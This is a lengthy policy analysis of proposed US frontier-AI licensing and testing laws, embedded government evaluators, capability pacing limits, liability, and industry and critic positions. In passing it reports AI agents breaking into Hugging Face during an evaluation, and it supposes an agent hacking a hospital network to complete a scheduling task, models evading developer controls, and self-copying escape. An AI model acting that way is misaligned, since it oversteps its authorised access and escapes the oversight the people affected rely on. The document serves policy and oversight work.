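Opponents of licensing often argue that it protects established companies. If an application cost $10 million to prepare, that would be about 12% of the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at $3 per chip-hour. Large developers would hardly notice the expense. A start-up could probably raise the money too, but the delay might hurt it more than the expense. If it had no other product and spent $30 million a month, it would spend $60 million during a two-month review before making its first sale.

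A regulator could avoid some of this burden by waiving the fee for a small AI developer's first application and by reviewing first-time applicants' models sooner. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug application, but it can waive the fee for a small company's first one. The MONITOR Act would cover only advanced models, so most start-ups would never need a license, although a broad definition of "advanced" could change that.

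Licensing would be harder on developers of open models, as SB 1047 would have been, because users can remove the safeguards. The regulator might therefore approve a closed model and refuse an equally capable open one. That would be justified for a model that could help someone make a nerve agent, but for models with milder risks, it could let the large companies that sell closed models dominate the market.

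A license can also protect its holder from lawsuits. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that FDA approval of certain medical devices blocks many state lawsuits over their safety, but a year later it allowed similar lawsuits over prescription drugs. The MONITOR Act would leave stronger state laws in place, which should help people who sue developers. Congress could avoid years of argument by specifying that approval of a model is not a defense in these lawsuits.

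### Political leverage

A developer that needs a license for every major product has a good reason to stay on friendly terms with whoever issues it. Officials can exploit this by delaying one company's approval a few weeks longer than a rival's, even if they never refuse an application. The company may then avoid criticizing the president or turning down a military contract.

Something similar has happened in broadcasting. In early 1973, while the Washington Post was investigating Watergate, groups that included allies of President Nixon challenged the licenses of two Florida television stations owned by the newspaper's parent company. Nixon had privately predicted that the Post would have trouble renewing its licenses. The company kept both licenses after a long and expensive fight.

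Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice of clearing models informally. If so, officials already have much of the leverage that critics fear, and a statute could limit it by, for example, requiring written reasons and letting a court review them. Anthropic would presumably have welcomed those protections when officials ordered it to cut off access to Fable 5.

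Using IVOs should also help. If an IVO had found a model safe, a regulator that refused to approve the model would have to explain why it disagreed, and a judge could compare the two assessments. This protection is limited because the regulator would belong to the Commerce Department, whose leaders answer to the president, and because a court might rule too late to help. A firm deadline would protect developers better against deliberate delay, if the testers could meet it.

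Limits on officials can also go too far. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model's release than it already was. A good licensing law would have to let the regulator act on incomplete evidence while making it harder for the regulator to act out of political spite.

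### Models that never leave the company

A license to release a model does not address harm the model causes before release. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, involved no customer. A developer might also use an unreleased model to write its security software or train the next model, and thieves could steal it at any time.

Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would require approval before a model is released, and that the SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal or external deployment. This suggests that a developer could use an unapproved model internally under the MONITOR Act, unless another provision prevents it. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff promises oversight of the most advanced and dangerous "AI development", so the bill may place other duties on developers before release.

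A license that covers only releases could even increase the time a model spends in use without approval. During a 56-day review, Larkfield's engineers could keep using a model that nobody outside the company could buy. They might spend that time fixing its weaknesses or building a more powerful successor.

Drug and aircraft regulators also control testing before a product is approved for sale. A drug company generally has to notify the FDA before it first tests a new drug on people, then wait 30 days in case the agency objects. A manufacturer needs an experimental certificate before it can test-fly a new aircraft. Anyone who cites these industries in favor of licensing should therefore want some control over developers' internal use of models too. In their September coalition letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked for more examination of models before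 both internal and external deployment.

Requiring full approval for every internal experiment would be excessive, since developers have to run a model to find out whether it is safe. The 30-day notice for drug trials is a better starting point. Before giving a new model access to the internet, to its own code or to the training of other models, a developer could notify the regulator and describe how it would contain the model and shut it down. The regulator could then object before an accident like the one in July.

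## The SAFE AI Act: government evaluators inside AI companies

The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test each new model before the developer used it internally, and again before anyone outside the company got it. Its sponsors are Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They released an outline on November 19, 2026, and the text of a discussion draft on December 2, Targeted News Service reports. Sponsors circulate a discussion draft for comment before introducing a bill, so the details may change.

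Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three leading proposals. Its sponsors describe it in different tones in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Maloy said companies ought to show they have done their homework before their systems go into wide use. The draft goes further than Maloy's description because it also covers models that only the developer's own staff can use.

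### What evaluators could do from inside

Some developers have already agreed to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic made its arrangement with Accenture in September, and OpenAI has since announced that it is allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*). These arrangements are voluntary, but the SAFE AI Act would require developers to accept evaluators who work for the government.

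The closest American precedent is in nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors full time at every operating plant, pays them itself, and recovers most of its budget from fees on the industry. It has traditionally moved inspectors to another plant after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

Even so, resident inspectors can miss problems. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate into the reactor's steel lid for years. When workers found the hole in March 2002, only a thin inner lining still held back the pressure. The commission had let the owner postpone an inspection that would have revealed the damage sooner. The officials involved worked for the government and had no fee to lose, but the commission's inspector general concluded that they had wanted to spare the company the expense.

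Working on the developer's premises also avoids the spying risk in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because evaluators don't need to take away a copy of the model's weights.

The draft's reach will depend heavily on what counts as internal deployment. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary company with the 20-question safety framework, finishes training a coding model on March 1 and wants it to start writing the company's security software on March 15. That is clearly internal deployment, so the evaluators would test the model first. The case is less clear if Larkfield's engineers have been using unfinished versions since January. A narrow definition could also leave out evaluations, as California's SB 1047 did, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in one. On-site evaluators could check that a test environment is properly sealed before a test begins, but only if the law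 makes that part of their job.

### Government standards and the power to block a release

Models would have to meet government safety standards, as Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies had urged in their September letter. Larkfield would be judged against those standards rather than its own framework, so it could no longer pass by promising little. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers that broke the rules would face civil penalties.

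Hashim and colleagues use the term "licensing" only for the MONITOR Act, but the SAFE AI Act could turn out to be little different. If a government evaluator has to confirm that a model meets the standards before release, the developer needs something very like a license. If the developer can instead declare that its own model meets them, the Secretary would have to step in to stop a release, and might do so too late.

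The standards don't exist yet. Khan, writing about OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence by the most technically capable party it deals with. For frontier models, that party is the developer. Embedding could make this worse, since evaluators would hear the developer's view of a sensible standard every day and critics' views only rarely. The government could reduce the problem by having people who work outside the companies write the standards, and by publishing drafts for comment.

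### Limits on how fast capabilities may grow

The draft's most unusual power concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of building better AI. CAISI could require a company to specify and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight." Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, and that no earlier bill directly addresses the pace of development.

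Inputs are much easier to limit than capabilities. Suppose CAISI held Larkfield to 10^27 training operations a year. An evaluator could check the total against the company's chip records. But if Larkfield found a way to train equally good models with half the computation, the same allowance would be enough to train a model that previously took 2 × 10^27 operations. Further improvements would keep weakening the limit, and would do so fastest at a company whose AI was discovering them, which is the situation the power is meant for.

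A limit on capabilities would avoid that problem, but a developer doesn't know exactly what a model can do until it has trained it. Larkfield would have to pause training at intervals, test the unfinished model, and stop if it had improved too much. Evaluators already on site could run those tests, but they would still need to know which abilities count and how to score them. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. She argues that a duty to monitor something the field cannot define binds no one until a measure exists.

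Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI only to track these trends, including how AI systems research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. That would produce the data needed to set a sensible limit. Congress could reasonably fund CAISI's monitoring now, whatever it decides about limits.

The wording is also somewhat unclear about who chooses the number. If companies set their own bounds, Larkfield will pick one it never expects to reach. CAISI would need clear authority to reject that bound.

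### Should the government or private bodies do the testing?

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on private IVOs, while the SAFE AI Act has the government test models. The strongest argument for government testing is that the government doesn't need the developer as a client. Private assessors do, and rules about fees only partly solve that problem. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But an evaluator paid a flat fee would still want the developer to renew its contract. In the Gujarat trial, auditors reported much more truthfully under a package of changes that included no longer letting plants choose or pay their auditors.

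The government also knows things that private testers cannot lawfully know, especially about weapons, but it cannot yet use this knowledge everywhere. Khan writes that using classified intelligence in model evaluations would require clearances, data-sharing arrangements and cooperation between agencies that do not exist in usable form, and that putting these in place may be harder than gathering the intelligence was. For nuclear weapons, the Energy Department already has the staff and the classified information, so CAISI's evaluators might do best to enlist its help.

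Khan suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. Private assessment suits an industry with thousands of firms, where a government inspectorate would have to be enormous. With five customers, there would also be little competition between private assessors.

The best argument for private bodies is that they can pay evaluators more than the government can. Most federal civil servants cannot earn much above $200,000, and a leading AI company may pay an experienced researcher several times that. Federal hiring often takes months, and a security clearance adds more. An evaluator on a government salary might also hope for a job at the company being evaluated, which would create a conflict of interest.

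Congress could let the government pay evaluators more than the standard federal scale, as it already does for the Securities and Exchange Commission and the main banking regulators. Britain put £100 million into its AI testing body in 2023 and recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so good people will sometimes take a pay cut for this work. A cooling-off period before an evaluator could join a developer would reduce the conflict of interest but make hiring even harder.

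The argument for competition in methods has merit because a single tester has a single set of blind spots. Suppose two testers each miss 20% of dangerous models. Only 4% will get past both if their misses are independent, but 20% still will if the second tester copies the first one's methods. A government monopoly would miss the same kinds of danger at every company.

Government testers also answer to politicians. A Commerce Secretary who wanted to help or punish a company could pressure the people writing the reports. Private testers with their own reputations would be harder to silence.

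The developer should neither choose nor pay the tester, and only people with clearances can test for the most sensitive weapons knowledge. Neither point requires every evaluator to be a civil servant. CAISI could place its own staff in each company, hire private groups to test for deception and loss of control, and pay those groups from a fee on developers. The private groups would then work for the government, and CAISI could have two of them test the same model in different ways. It is still uncertain whether the government can recruit enough good evaluators and whether it would let them work without interference.

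### Could CAISI keep up?

Khan says of OpenAI's plan that compulsory testing binds developers only as far as CAISI can keep up with their releases. The same limit applies to the SAFE AI Act. It provides stronger powers, but evaluators still need the capacity to test the models, and a rushed evaluator may approve one after a superficial look.

Evaluators would have a heavy workload. If five developers each finished a major model every three months, testing each model before internal use and again before release would require 40 tests a year. CAISI had completed a little over 40 evaluations by May 2026, about 21 months after it signed its first agreements with developers. It would have to work nearly twice as fast, and the new tests would need to be more thorough because they would carry legal consequences. Testing minor updates would add to the total.

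In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. If each person cost $300,000 in pay and overheads, that would cover 33 people, or fewer than seven for each of five companies, and leave nothing for computing power. The $100 million a year in the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have run from fiscal 2027 through 2029, according to Your AI Reference (2026). With that much, CAISI could place 20 evaluators in each company for $30 million and spend the other $70 million on computing power, secure offices and research into better tests.

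An authorization only permits Congress to spend the money, and a later Congress could provide less. Fees would be steadier. Five developers paying $20 million each would cover the whole $100 million, and $20 million would be a small expense for companies that spend billions on training.

CAISI's legal position is also weak for a body with this much to do. Lutnick re-established it by announcement, and a successor could reorganize it the same way. The June draft would have established the center in law, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Developers now voluntarily give the center models without safeguards, but they may become less forthcoming if new powers let it limit their growth.

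### The 18-month wait

The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, but most of the draft's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem.

OpenAI's releases show how much models can change in 18 months. In late June 2026 officials were asking the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. By December 3, Mowshowitz notes, its latest model was GPT-6.2 Astra. Eighteen months is more than three times as long as that interval. Eighteen months before the sponsors published their draft, OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. Detailed testing rules written then would have been for models that are now several generations old.

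Still, other proposals are not much quicker. The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act and assumes that Congress passes each federal bill on March 1, 2027.

| Measure | Date |
|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act: emergency orders | Soon after March 1, 2027 |
| Illinois law: yearly audits begin | January 1, 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act: deadline to hire compliance auditors | March 1, 2028 |
| SAFE AI Act: most other measures | September 1, 2028 |
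| FRONTIER Act: first IVO assessments due | February to August 2029 |

Government evaluators could therefore be at work before the FRONTIER Act's first private assessments were due. The SAFE AI Act would also leave stronger state laws in place, so California's disclosure rules and the Illinois audits would continue in the meantime. This draft avoids Khan's main worry about OpenAI's plan, which was that Congress would override state laws before the federal replacement worked.

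In their November statement, the sponsors gave no reason for a delay. The government would probably need the time to write standards, take public comments, hire evaluators and get them clearances. Even 18 months may not be enough. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and Khan observes that four years later the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report. That is an easier question than how fast a model's abilities may grow.

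The emergency power would only partly fill the gap, because the Secretary would have to learn of a danger before acting on it. Jacobs described the power as a targeted way to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Until the evaluators arrived, the warning would have to come from CAISI's voluntary tests, a whistleblower, an incident report or the company itself.

A staggered start would make better use of the time. Khan considers public disclosure the easiest part of a federal law to set up quickly, because state laws and the companies' existing reports provide templates, so there is little reason to delay it. CAISI could place a few evaluators in each company within, say, three months, before any standard exists, to watch how developers test their models and report what they see. These evaluators would have no pass mark to apply, but the people writing the standards would learn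 much more about the work, and the Secretary would have someone inside each company who could warn of dangers.

### Liability alongside testing

The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose a delivery company asks Larkfield's AI agent to fix its schedule, and the agent breaks into a hospital's network to get data, causing $40 million in damage. Under ordinary negligence law, the hospital would have to prove that Larkfield failed to take reasonable care, and Larkfield would hold most of the evidence. If the draft makes developers pay however careful they were, the hospital would only have to prove what the agent did and how much damage it caused. Larkfield would then have a reason to prevent even break-ins that no evaluator had thought to test for.

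The rule's scope depends heavily on the meaning of "unintended." If a criminal tells the agent to attack the hospital, the criminal intended the attack but Larkfield did not. A court might decide that the rule covers only agents acting on their own, which would exclude many of the biological and cyber risks that the other bills address. The delivery company may also have been careless in how much access it gave the agent, so the law would need a way to divide liability. The Hawley–Murphy proposal on hacking would apply to both developers and operators.

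Testing matters most for the largest disasters, where liability works badly. A company worth $500 billion cannot pay for $1 trillion in damage, so the second half of the loss gives it no extra reason to be careful. For smaller harms, liability often works better than testing, since 20 evaluators cannot foresee every way an agent might misbehave, while the company pays for whatever happens. Khan makes a related point about OpenAI's plan, in which liability for severe harm would give the other duties consequences.

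Victims could rarely sue the government for its evaluators' carelessness, because federal law protects officials' judgment calls. That protection doesn't apply when officials skip a required step. In 1988 the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine that regulators had allegedly licensed without receiving the required test data. Clear testing procedures would therefore give victims some recourse against the government, whereas the July FRONTIER Act would make private IVOs immune from almost all such lawsuits.

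Courts can apply a liability rule without new evaluators, standards or clearances. The sponsors could have that part of the act take effect on the day it becomes law, so developers would be liable for their models' break-ins while CAISI was still hiring.

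## What companies, campaigners and opponents say about compulsory testing

By late 2026, several of the companies these bills would regulate were asking for compulsory testing. They disagreed with campaigners, and partly with each other, about who should set the standards, whether a bad result should stop a release, and how much the public should see. Opponents in the Trump administration suspected the biggest companies of wanting rules that would hurt their competitors.

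### OpenAI: from licenses to tests that cannot stop a release

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new government agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. The agency would be able to withdraw the license of a developer that broke its safety standards. Altman also wanted audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape.

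OpenAI was less enthusiastic about actual legislation and opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Axios (2025) wrote in an interview with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, that by March 2025 the big AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to talking about growth and beating China. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman about requiring government approval before AI models go on sale, and Altman said that would be "disastrous."

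OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law revived compulsory testing but not the license. Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year. Organizations certified by CAISI, the government's testing center, would also periodically assess the most capable developers, including their internal use of models. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would evaluate the most capable models before release. It would not have the power to block them, but the developer would have to publish the findings and its response.

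OpenAI was therefore asking for weaker government powers than Altman had requested in 2023, though its models had become far more capable. The blueprint argues that good evaluation needs many sources of expertise, not a "single institutional gatekeeper." Khan accepts that there is real value in not having a government censor stand between a company and its product. But she points out that the design removes the system's only hard stop, and that penalties after a catastrophe do not undo it.

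While Congress was deadlocked, OpenAI turned to state legislation. Lehane calls the strategy "reverse federalism," in which states pass similar laws and Congress later copies them. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 1047, said he was pleasantly surprised when OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit law, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. He had reason to be surprised, because in 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that later campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act.

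In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on September 9, 2026, to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors, and admitted that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of them before a recent jump in capabilities. In *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Stanciuc (2026) cautioned that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

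Within a week Lehane told lawmakers that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. This was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment in a bill. CBS News described it as the first time OpenAI had backed such a mandate at all, but the June blueprint had already called for yearly audits. Lehane was supporting the Act's requirement for independent audits, which does not commit OpenAI to the Act's emergency orders. Those orders fit poorly with the blueprint.

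### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's public proposals would give the government more power than OpenAI's would. In June 2026, Anthropic published a framework modeled on aviation safety alongside Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which describes political institutions as slow. According to Khan, the framework would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

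The draft bill that Anthropic then showed to congressional offices was much narrower. According to Politico, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report imminent dangers within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

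The size thresholds match the FRONTIER Act's, but the list of causes is shorter and, going by Politico's summary, leaves out chemical weapons. If Larkfield, the imaginary company with the 20-question safety framework, had a model that could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, the government could not block it.

Hashim judged Anthropic's leaked draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it read as if the company's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that the company agreed to revise the draft.

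Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legal language for a few offices that had asked for it. He said it left out some things Anthropic would eventually like in law, partly because the company's newest ideas were not ready to draft. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) still took the draft as a sign of what Anthropic would settle for, because a draft from a leading developer tends to become the starting point for negotiation.

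Six weeks after the leak Anthropic's chief executive asked for much more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause in AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, but argues that developers must slow down enough to stay safe. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants in law:

1. Developers would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
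2. Government agencies, or private organizations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block releases, internal use and training runs that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Evaluators embedded in each company would have "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
4. A "speed limit" would make developers wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
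5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei had earlier considered limiting the computing power that developers use for research as the fifth principle. According to Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, he now prefers to have an agency block models that reach set levels of capability without matching safety and security. Unlike a cap on computing power, this would reward developers for better precautions, but a chip count is much easier to verify than a level of capability.

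Stanton reports that Amodei favors compulsory testing because the public would be in danger if even one company broke ranks. This is a stronger argument than the claim that companies cannot be trusted, because it holds even if most of them are careful. It also explains why he wants the rules to cover every frontier developer, not only those that volunteer.

The table compares OpenAI's blueprint with Anthropic's two recent proposals.

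| | OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) | Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Amodei's principles (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who would test** | CAISI before release, plus private auditors and assessors | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Government agencies or private bodies they license, plus embedded evaluators |
| **Could the government block a release?** | No | Only for an imminent catastrophe from one of the listed causes | Yes, if the risk to the public is unacceptable |
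| **Could it stop a training run?** | No | Politico's summary mentions only a model's release and use | Yes |
| **State laws on the same risks** | Overridden | Some overridden | Mostly kept, with federal law as a minimum |

### What a 60- or 90-day wait would do

Amodei proposes that the law require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and has delayed training its next model from November to January, Parekh reports. Amodei told readers that no security incident caused the delay.

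The difference between 14 and 90 days is large at the current pace. Suppose Larkfield finishes a much stronger model every 91 days. After a 14-day wait, each model could work on research for 77 days before its successor arrived. A 60-day wait would leave 31 days, and a 90-day wait would leave one, so Larkfield would almost always be doing its research with the previous generation. Anthropic's own rule is therefore fairly weak evidence of how the proposed law would work.

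The effectiveness of a waiting period would depend heavily on how the law defined "significantly greater capabilities." If regulators compared each model only with the one before it, Larkfield could avoid the waiting period by releasing six small improvements instead of one large one. Comparing each model with the last one that had completed a waiting period would prevent this.

The definition would also affect competition between developers. If every developer had to wait whenever it surpassed its own earlier models, a company two months behind the leader would stay about two months behind. If only models that advanced the whole industry had to wait, the leader would wait and its rivals could catch up. By some measures Anthropic is the leader, so asking for the second version would go against its commercial interests.

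In an essay OpenAI published on the same day as Amodei's, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. Parekh notes that the essay didn't specify a role for government, a waiting period or a means of enforcement.

### Google, Microsoft, xAI and Meta

The other large developers have said less or been less consistent. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) grouped Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, with Altman and Amodei as AI leaders who had converged on regulation, though Google had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier.

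Microsoft asked for licensing in 2023, soon after Altman did, and wanted it to cover both highly capable models and the data centers that run them. Elon Musk supported SB 1047 and responded favorably to Amodei's first essay on pacing in September 2026. His company xAI has done less than its rivals to describe its own precautions, so his support for rules is weak evidence of how xAI would behave under them.

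Meta seems the most reluctant. It opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 it set up a political committee to support state candidates who favored lighter AI regulation. It also has more to lose from rules on open models than companies with closed models.

Some of the industry's new interest in legislation comes from wanting predictable rules and has little to do with safety. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reported in June that AI executives wanted a formal framework because officials had imposed sudden export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's latest model. A company can reasonably prefer strict rules it can plan for to lenient treatment that officials might change.

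### Campaigners want the government to set the standards

Twenty organizations and five individuals signed a September 16, 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026). The signers included Common Cause, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute, along with Bores and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Their main request was that the government, "not AI companies," should set binding standards. They also asked for mandatory, independent audits.

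The letter's signers argue that voluntary openness reveals only what companies choose to share. The letter accuses developers of not being fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. It says that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies follow good practice or even their own commitments. A compulsory audit against a company's own framework would show only whether the company keeps its commitments, so the signers also wanted government standards.

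The letter is vaguer about what should happen after a bad test result. It calls for "enforceable" standards but, unlike Amodei's plan, not for a power to block a model. This vagueness was probably necessary to get twenty groups with different priorities to sign.

Other critics object to the companies' influence on the rules, regardless of what the rules require. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, compared developers to players who want to referee their own match, and told Axios that "regulation should never come from industry." In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a persistent critic of manifestos by technology executives, objected more specifically to Amodei's September essay. He agreed that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

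Amodei had compared outside monitors at Anthropic to the examiners who supervise banks. Karpf replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank examiners have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November essay's proposal would let the government stop a release or a training run, which partly addresses this objection. It does not address Karpf's more basic point that a company's moral concerns and financial interests will sometimes conflict, and that the public should not depend on which the company puts first.

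Leahy's rule would be hard to follow completely. Most people who know how to test frontier models work for developers or used to, and Khan thinks some industry input is unavoidable. She suggests controlling that input by having the government publish its methods, have independent experts check them, and keep the final say over the text.

### How much of a review should the public see?

Everyone in this debate favors some transparency, but they mean different things by it. OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to publish CAISI's findings on each model, while the periodic technical assessments would go to CAISI. Amodei would have companies disclose serious incidents but share the sensitive details only with evaluators or regulators. The coalition asked for the evaluations themselves to be "transparent."

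There are good reasons to withhold some material. A full report on Larkfield's nerve-agent tests would include the prompts that got past its safeguards, which would help someone planning a poisoning. A report on how its models speed up research might help a competitor speed up its own.

Companies can also use these reasons to hide embarrassing results. OpenAI's blueprint would let developers make "appropriate redactions" to their safety reports for security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Khan says those categories are broad enough to cover almost anything. She adds that the yearly audit would not help, because the auditor would check whether the developer followed its framework, not whether its public report was complete. She wants a standard list of what each report must contain, a regulator that holds the full version, and someone with authority to settle disputes over redactions.

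A standard list of what to publish could include results but leave out methods. Larkfield could publish that testers got past its safeguards in 2 of 40 attempts, how long they had, whether they could test the model without safeguards, and what they recommended. A poisoner could not learn from this which prompts worked. The number might embarrass Larkfield, but most of these proposals provide few other penalties for a poor result.

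The competitive objection is harder to answer, because rivals would benefit from learning that AI had doubled the speed of a company's research, even without knowing how. This is also among the facts the public most needs to know. A regulator could publish a combined figure for all developers, but with only five of them, a rival might guess whose research had accelerated.

### The charge of regulatory capture

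David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, has been the most prominent critic of the companies' motives. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* notes that Vice President JD Vance had earlier suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors.

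Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has come to control its regulator. Sacks alleges something slightly different. According to Fortune (2026), he argues that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open models. Both could happen, and they call for different remedies.

The best evidence for Sacks's version would be a fall in the number of serious competitors after a testing law took effect, but no such law has been in force long enough to show that. For now, the evidence has to come from the proposals, and whether companies ask for rules that would hurt their rivals more and resist rules that would hurt themselves.

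Axios argues that compliance costs favor incumbents because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint a "tollbooth" that a start-up would reach just as it tried to enter the top tier, and notes that the blueprint does not specify the threshold or who pays.

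The FRONTIER Act does specify a threshold, and the cost of an audit looks small for a developer that has just reached it. A developer needs no outside audit until it has spent $1 billion on AI in three years, or about $333 million a year on average. A hypothetical $5 million audit would add 1.5% to that annual spending, compared with 0.01% for a company spending $50 billion a year. The burden is uneven, but 1.5% would not keep many competitors out. Waiting for a scarce evaluator could do more harm, especially if evaluators served their biggest clients first.

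Some less noticed provisions would probably help large developers more:

- **Government purchasing.** OpenAI's blueprint would ban federal agencies from using frontier models that have not had a recognized safety evaluation. Companies that already have testing agreements with CAISI could qualify sooner than a newcomer.
- **Industry-shaped standards.** OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measures of self-improving AI together with developers. Khan warns that a neutral law resting on benchmarks written by industry is in effect an industry regime, and she thinks this influence would outlast any clause in the statute.
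- **Limits on Chinese competitors.** Amodei wants tighter export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. This may be good security policy. It would also protect Anthropic's sales from cheaper Chinese models more directly than any safety test.

Other provisions would burden the leading companies most. A ban on training dangerous models would have little effect on start-ups, which cannot afford to train one. For the same reason, start-ups would be little affected by embedded evaluators or by the wait before a model may work on its successor. Amodei asks for all of these, and Parekh reports that he also does not want compliance with the rules to shield companies from lawsuits. Taking these positions would be an odd strategy for a company that only wanted to burden its competitors.

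Khan also points out that a duty to report incidents falls mainly on companies that keep their models closed, because developers cannot see what happens to a model once people have downloaded it.

Investors' reactions are weak evidence either way. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's essay. Shareholders may have expected protection from competition, or they may have been relieved that the 14-day wait was so short. Testing the charge this way would require comparing Anthropic's shares with its rivals' on several occasions when a law became more or less likely.

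Sacks's charge fits some of the proposals much better than others. OpenAI's blueprint combines modest testing with an override of state laws and no power to block, which would suit a large developer. Anthropic's October draft has some of the same features. Amodei's November principles are the hardest to explain as self-interest, but they are only principles. Anthropic's motives will be easier to judge when Congress debates a bill that contains them and the company must decide how hard to lobby for the expensive parts.

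The companies mainly reply that the rules would apply only to them. Lehane wants requirements for "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, not for start-ups or researchers. He also argues that frontier developers already write their own rules for severe risks, so public standards would reduce their power. This is a strong answer to Sacks, who told CBS News in September that safety was up to the developers and that fears of AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Leaving safety to the developers would not address the worry that big companies will control the rules.

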